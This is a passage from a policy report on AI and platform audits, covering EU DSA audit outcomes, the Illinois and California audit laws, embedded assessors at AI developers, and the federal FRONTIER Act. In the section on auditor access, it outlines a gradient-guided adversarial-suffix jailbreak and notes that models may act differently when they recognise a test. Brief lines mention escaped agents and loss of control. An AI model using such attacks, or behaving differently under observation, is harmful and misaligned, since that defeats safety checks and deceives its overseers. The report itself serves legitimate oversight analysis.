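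The first reports, on 19 services, appeared in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the platforms already had a relationship with their auditor. Two smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI, audited X and Wikipedia respectively.

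The results look severe. In the first round, 18 of the 19 services got a negative report, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* names Wikipedia as the only exception. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 services got a negative opinion, Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. KPMG, which does some of these audits, gives the same figures.

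But a service gets a negative opinion overall if it fails a single obligation. Suppose a platform has 178 obligations and an independent 98% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing all of them is

0.98^178 ≈ 0.03.

A platform that follows nearly all the rules would therefore usually get the same negative overall opinion as one that ignores half of them.

The auditors criticized platforms much less over systemic risk. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most conclusions on the systemic risk rules were positive or positive with comments. Only X received any negative ones. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some measure against it. For example, platforms must assess systemic risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical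 impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to assess a launch, instead of deciding whether a particular launch had needed an assessment.

### What X did with a critical auditor

FTI Consulting found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but did not provide that assessment. The audit uncovered problems that an outsider could not have discovered from X's published statements.

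X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these rules, arguing that the European Commission was investigating the same subjects and might reach different conclusions. X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the subjects the Commission was investigating.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. For this reason, auditors in the first round gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok complied with parts of the systemic-risk rules. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

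*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no legal basis for skipping subjects that are under investigation. The DSA requires auditors to assess compliance, and an investigation makes their view more useful. FTI reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating it. An auditor can reasonably state that new evidence might change its opinion, but this is true of every audit.

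X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and AliExpress also changed, while the other 17 services kept theirs. But auditors can see from X's example that a critical report can lose them a client. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules and was still investigating its handling of systemic risk at the time.

### Auditors who would not interpret the rules

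Holznagel also criticizes the auditors for deciding so little themselves. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of each legal rule as its criterion and, where the text was vague, added Facebook's own definition. Its contract with Meta stated that EY would not interpret the law. For instance, Facebook decided that users post illegal content "frequently" if they do so seven times in a year. EY reported this definition but did not assess whether it was too lenient.

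The auditors also did little testing. Platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and nonprofits had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting when users chose it. EY did not identify this as a problem, although anyone with an account could have tested the setting. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected some code and documents but declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements.

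FTI did more, using readability tests to check whether X's terms were in plain language. Holznagel thinks this ambition partly explains why FTI found more violations, though he adds that X may simply have committed more. Albert is less impressed, because even FTI concentrated on gaps in X's procedures. The auditors' caution is easier to understand for systemic risk, where the law is new and broad, than for something as specific as a phone setting.

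### Lessons for the first Illinois audits

Illinois auditors will probably do best where a developer's framework contains specific commitments. The European auditors readily checked whether documents existed, but seldom decided whether a platform had judged its risks correctly. A commitment to 30 days of outside testing is easy to audit. If the commitment is to "appropriate" testing, an auditor like EY will probably ask the developer what it considers appropriate. Relying on the company's view was a poor reading of the European law, which sets its own standards, but it would be closer to what Illinois law requires, because there the developer writes the framework.

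The silence during investigations could also recur. California is suing OpenAI over its escaped agents, and the European Commission may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. If these cases are still open in 2028, an auditor might decline to assess how the companies contain their models, one of the subjects where the public most needs an independent opinion. The Illinois act requires the report to describe whether the developer has substantially complied. It does not provide for leaving subjects out, but it doesn't explicitly forbid this.

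Illinois developers will be as free as X to drop a critical auditor, because the ban on paying for a particular result does not stop them from hiring someone else the next year. X had to publish its reasons for rejecting FTI's recommendations. The Illinois act requires the auditor to make recommendations where there are material deviations, but does not require the developer to follow them or explain why it won't.

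A weak Illinois audit of a frontier developer would be harder to recognize than a weak audit of a platform, and therefore more dangerous. Nonprofits could test Facebook's settings themselves, so Holznagel could tell that EY had missed something. Nobody outside a frontier developer can repeat its internal tests or see who approved a release, and the published report may omit the relevant pages.

NYU Stern suggests that the emergency management agency issue guidance on what an adequate audit contains. In it, the agency could ask auditors to explain how they interpreted each vague promise, to give an opinion even during an investigation, and to report what the developer did about the previous year's recommendations. The guidance would not be binding, but readers could compare the first reports with it.

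## Who may audit, and with what access: state registers, embedded assessors and the federal bill

Illinois requires frontier developers to hire an auditor but lets each developer judge whether the auditor is competent. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one.

### California's register

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its certifications (if it has any), a list of the California laws it audits against, and a description of its procedures. The agency doesn't test applicants, and it must state on its website that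 registration is not an endorsement. Someone with no auditing expertise could probably register, but would need a competent team to carry out an audit lawfully.

SB 813 creates a higher rank of auditor, the "independent verification organization" (IVO), which must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The same agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. Working groups will help identify standards, and they must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Each IVO will report annually on its methods and on any funding change that affects its independence.

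The "new audit requirements" that Fox-Sowell (2026) describes in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* apply to auditors. SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If somebody later sues an audited company, the court can consider the audit but need not treat it as conclusive, so passing an audit gives no immunity. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

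The laws probably cover some bias audits. Both define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, and neither limits the definition to frontier models or catastrophes, although Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents SB 813 as a safety law in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A firm that checks whether an employer's safeguards against disparate impact satisfy California's employment law would probably have to register. A firm that only calculates impact ratios is harder to classify, because it measures results rather than controls and California doesn't require the calculation. An audit done solely for New York City's law seems to fall outside the definition, as does a laboratory test of a model's knowledge of pathogens. The agency can clarify all of this by regulation.

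AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not audit a system or process that it designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
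- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while working on the audit.

An earlier draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the client. The final law omits this wait, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client the day after signing the report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general, but AB 1405 sets no fines.

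A register would make it easier to catch some of the abuses seen in New York City. Registered auditors must report the limitations of each audit and keep their evidence for ten years, so a firm that used random scores would have to admit it or break the law. But the report goes only to the client, which doesn't have to publish it. The register also won't open until a year after Illinois's audit requirement begins.

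The study that Virginia's legislature ordered in HB 797 may also lead to a licensing law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition says it expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Answers, internals and records

AB 1405 gives registered auditors no right of access to the companies they audit. If a client withholds records, the auditor can only list what is missing in its report.

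Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the first full case for giving auditors wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that a tester who can only send prompts and read the answers may find faults but has little basis for concluding that there are none.

Access to the model's weights makes the search for faults much faster. In one common attack, the tester adds a meaningless string of, say, 20 tokens to a forbidden request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 20 × 50,000, or one million, ways to change a single token. A tester without the weights has to guess which changes might help, but one who has them can run one calculation backward through the model to estimate how much each change would raise the chance of a compliant answer, and then try only the most promising.

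The tester can also give the model a short round of extra training, which can reveal knowledge that the model's refusals hide. This matters because anyone who stole the weights could do the same. Test results are weaker evidence when the model recognizes the test, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

The remaining kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers the company's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. Suppose a developer ran ten versions of a test and published only the mildest result. An auditor could not discover this by experimenting with the model, but might by reading the company's records or talking to the staff who ran the tests.

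The same three kinds of access exist in hiring, but the first is more useful there. The screener's scores, combined with applicants' sex and race, are enough to calculate the impact ratio. If the screener marks applicants down for gaps in employment, its internal workings would show that. The vendor's emails would show whether anyone noticed and rejected a less unequal alternative, which matters in a lawsuit. CDT points out that assessors also have to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. They can look at past use of hiring software, but even complete access to a frontier developer won't show them how people will use a new model.

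Wider access is also risky, since an auditor who can copy the weights can leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's computers without receiving the weights, or having them work at secure sites under strict contracts.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state how much confidence it supports. Their four assurance levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Without such a label, a company whose auditor spent two weeks reading selected documents can call itself "audited" just like one whose auditor questioned staff and searched the logs. The levels describe only the strength of the evidence, though a reader could easily mistake a high level for a high degree of safety.

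### When the audited company pays

Illinois and SB 813 both prohibit companies from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. This prevents the crudest form of influence, but auditors still have a reason to please a company that might hire them again. Suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for another five years. If a harsh report would create a 50% chance of losing the client, writing it would cost the firm $7.5 million in expected fees, even without a contract term linking pay to the result. X's replacement of FTI Consulting after a critical audit shows that auditors do face this risk.

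One remedy is to let a government or another neutral body choose the auditor and pay it from a fund to which all the audited companies contribute. Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

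The Gujarat scheme would suit bias audits well because a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the employer's records, much as an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions. A judgment that a catastrophe is unlikely is harder to recheck, though a second auditor could check whether the first had read the logs it cited. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified firms, and very few are qualified to audit frontier developers.

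Regulation can also counter an auditor's fear of losing a client. A licensing body could withdraw a careless auditor's license, and a law could stop companies from dismissing an auditor before a fixed term ends. If the auditor must send its report to the regulator and the company at the same time, the company has less opportunity to negotiate the wording.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

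Some developers have voluntarily admitted outside evaluators. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, the research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

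| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| What the developer can redact | Narrow passages | Confidential information | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger security |
| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay | The developer must publish within 30 days |

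Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

METR's access at Anthropic is much better than anything Illinois guarantees, because someone who works inside a company can notice that nobody ran a test or hear that a team is worried about a release. But these assessors are less independent than bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank can't dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and could presumably end the arrangements. If an assessor finds a serious fault but publishes two months later because of a requested delay, customers may already have built products on the model.

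Unless the assessors judge the company against stated criteria, these arrangements are also better described as evaluations with unusually good access than as third-party audits in the sense used here. METR now works with both companies and may be able to compare their methods, as Brundage and colleagues hoped auditors would. But if METR overlooks a type of risk, it may overlook it at both companies.

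### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would turn some of this into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), quotes one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, calling the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect".

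The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It provides for two kinds of examination.

| | Compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
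| Question for the examiner | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Examiner | An independent third party | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

Each duty applies only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending figures in its column. The state laws exempt a start-up from their main duties if it has raised billions but sold little. The revenue figure for the compliance audit is low enough to close most of that gap.

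The bill's compliance audit follows the Illinois law almost word for word, with two improvements. The auditor can question staff and examine systems as well as read materials, and the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer be sure of a clean audit just by promising very little. The bill contradicts itself on whether officials would see the full report. One clause gives them a redacted copy, as in Illinois, but another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the department the unredacted version.

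The ongoing assessment is much more ambitious. An IVO would have to decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and the disaster it might cause would cost $5 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the disaster is below

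50 billion ÷ 5 trillion = 1%.

One competent assessor might put the chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, and no existing test could show which was right. Illinois auditors don't face this problem because they don't have to judge whether a developer's plan is good enough. The federal bill's definition also allows a very profitable and useful model to pose a large risk to people who gain nothing from it.

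IVOs would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The department and the US attorney general could see the full report, and the department could review redactions that looked too broad. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day. No US state law gives an auditor's finding such direct consequences.

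The bill leaves most rules about IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to regulation, but the department could license only IVOs that had shown their independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". This is stricter than requiring independence from the client. Goodfire, for instance, had Anthropic as an investor in 2025. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This threat could offset the temptation to please the client.

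People harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Carelessness would not be enough. Without some protection, few firms would accept work in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But Lam and colleagues count legal liability among the things that make a paid auditor trustworthy, and a firm with little other business might not be very afraid of losing its license.

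The duty to hire an IVO might also never begin. It would start a year after the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client. Before granting a license, the department would have to find the applicant's methods adequate to ensure acceptable safeguards. It might license nobody if officials apply that test strictly, or could license firms whose methods don't work if they are lenient.

The bill's incident rule is much simpler. It would require a developer to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

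In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit requirement.

### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reports. These areas cover most of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" is ambiguous, and a state could argue that it protects laws already in force. A court might well reject that argument, since the sponsors want a single national standard.

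State laws on discrimination would remain in force because the override concerns only catastrophic risk. New York City could still require bias audits, and California and Colorado could still regulate how employers use software. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue too, since it relies on laws that don't single out AI developers. California's register might also remain because it applies to auditors, but with few safety audits left under state law, it could end up being used mainly for bias audits.

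The states would lose less protection than this list suggests. The federal audit resembles the Illinois one, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. But the override has no end date, and states would lose the ability to go further if the federal rules turned out to be weak or the Commerce Department enforced them half-heartedly.

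The sponsors' June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden more than the current bill, but only temporarily. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could have displaced all three states' frontier laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the FRONTIER Act, describes the bill as the result of that draft.

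### Executive orders and the next Congress

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were promoting a similar measure by November. In December, President Trump also tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name.

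An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since that December. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is right about presidents but slightly too strong about agencies, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the authority. Congress has passed no general AI law that grants that authority. The order can still discourage states from passing new laws, since even a weak federal lawsuit is expensive to defend.

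Mollenkamp reports that a second order, which Trump signed shortly before the June draft appeared, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews may give officials useful information, but developers can decline them, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its present form before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. There is no sign that the FRONTIER Act has had a vote since then. If it doesn't pass during this Congress, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

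Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favor light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

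The new majority could keep the federal audits and drop the override, which would let states add stricter rules. This would satisfy opponents of preemption in both parties. But it would remove one of the developers' main reasons to support the bill, and the administration, which has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws, would be more likely to veto it.
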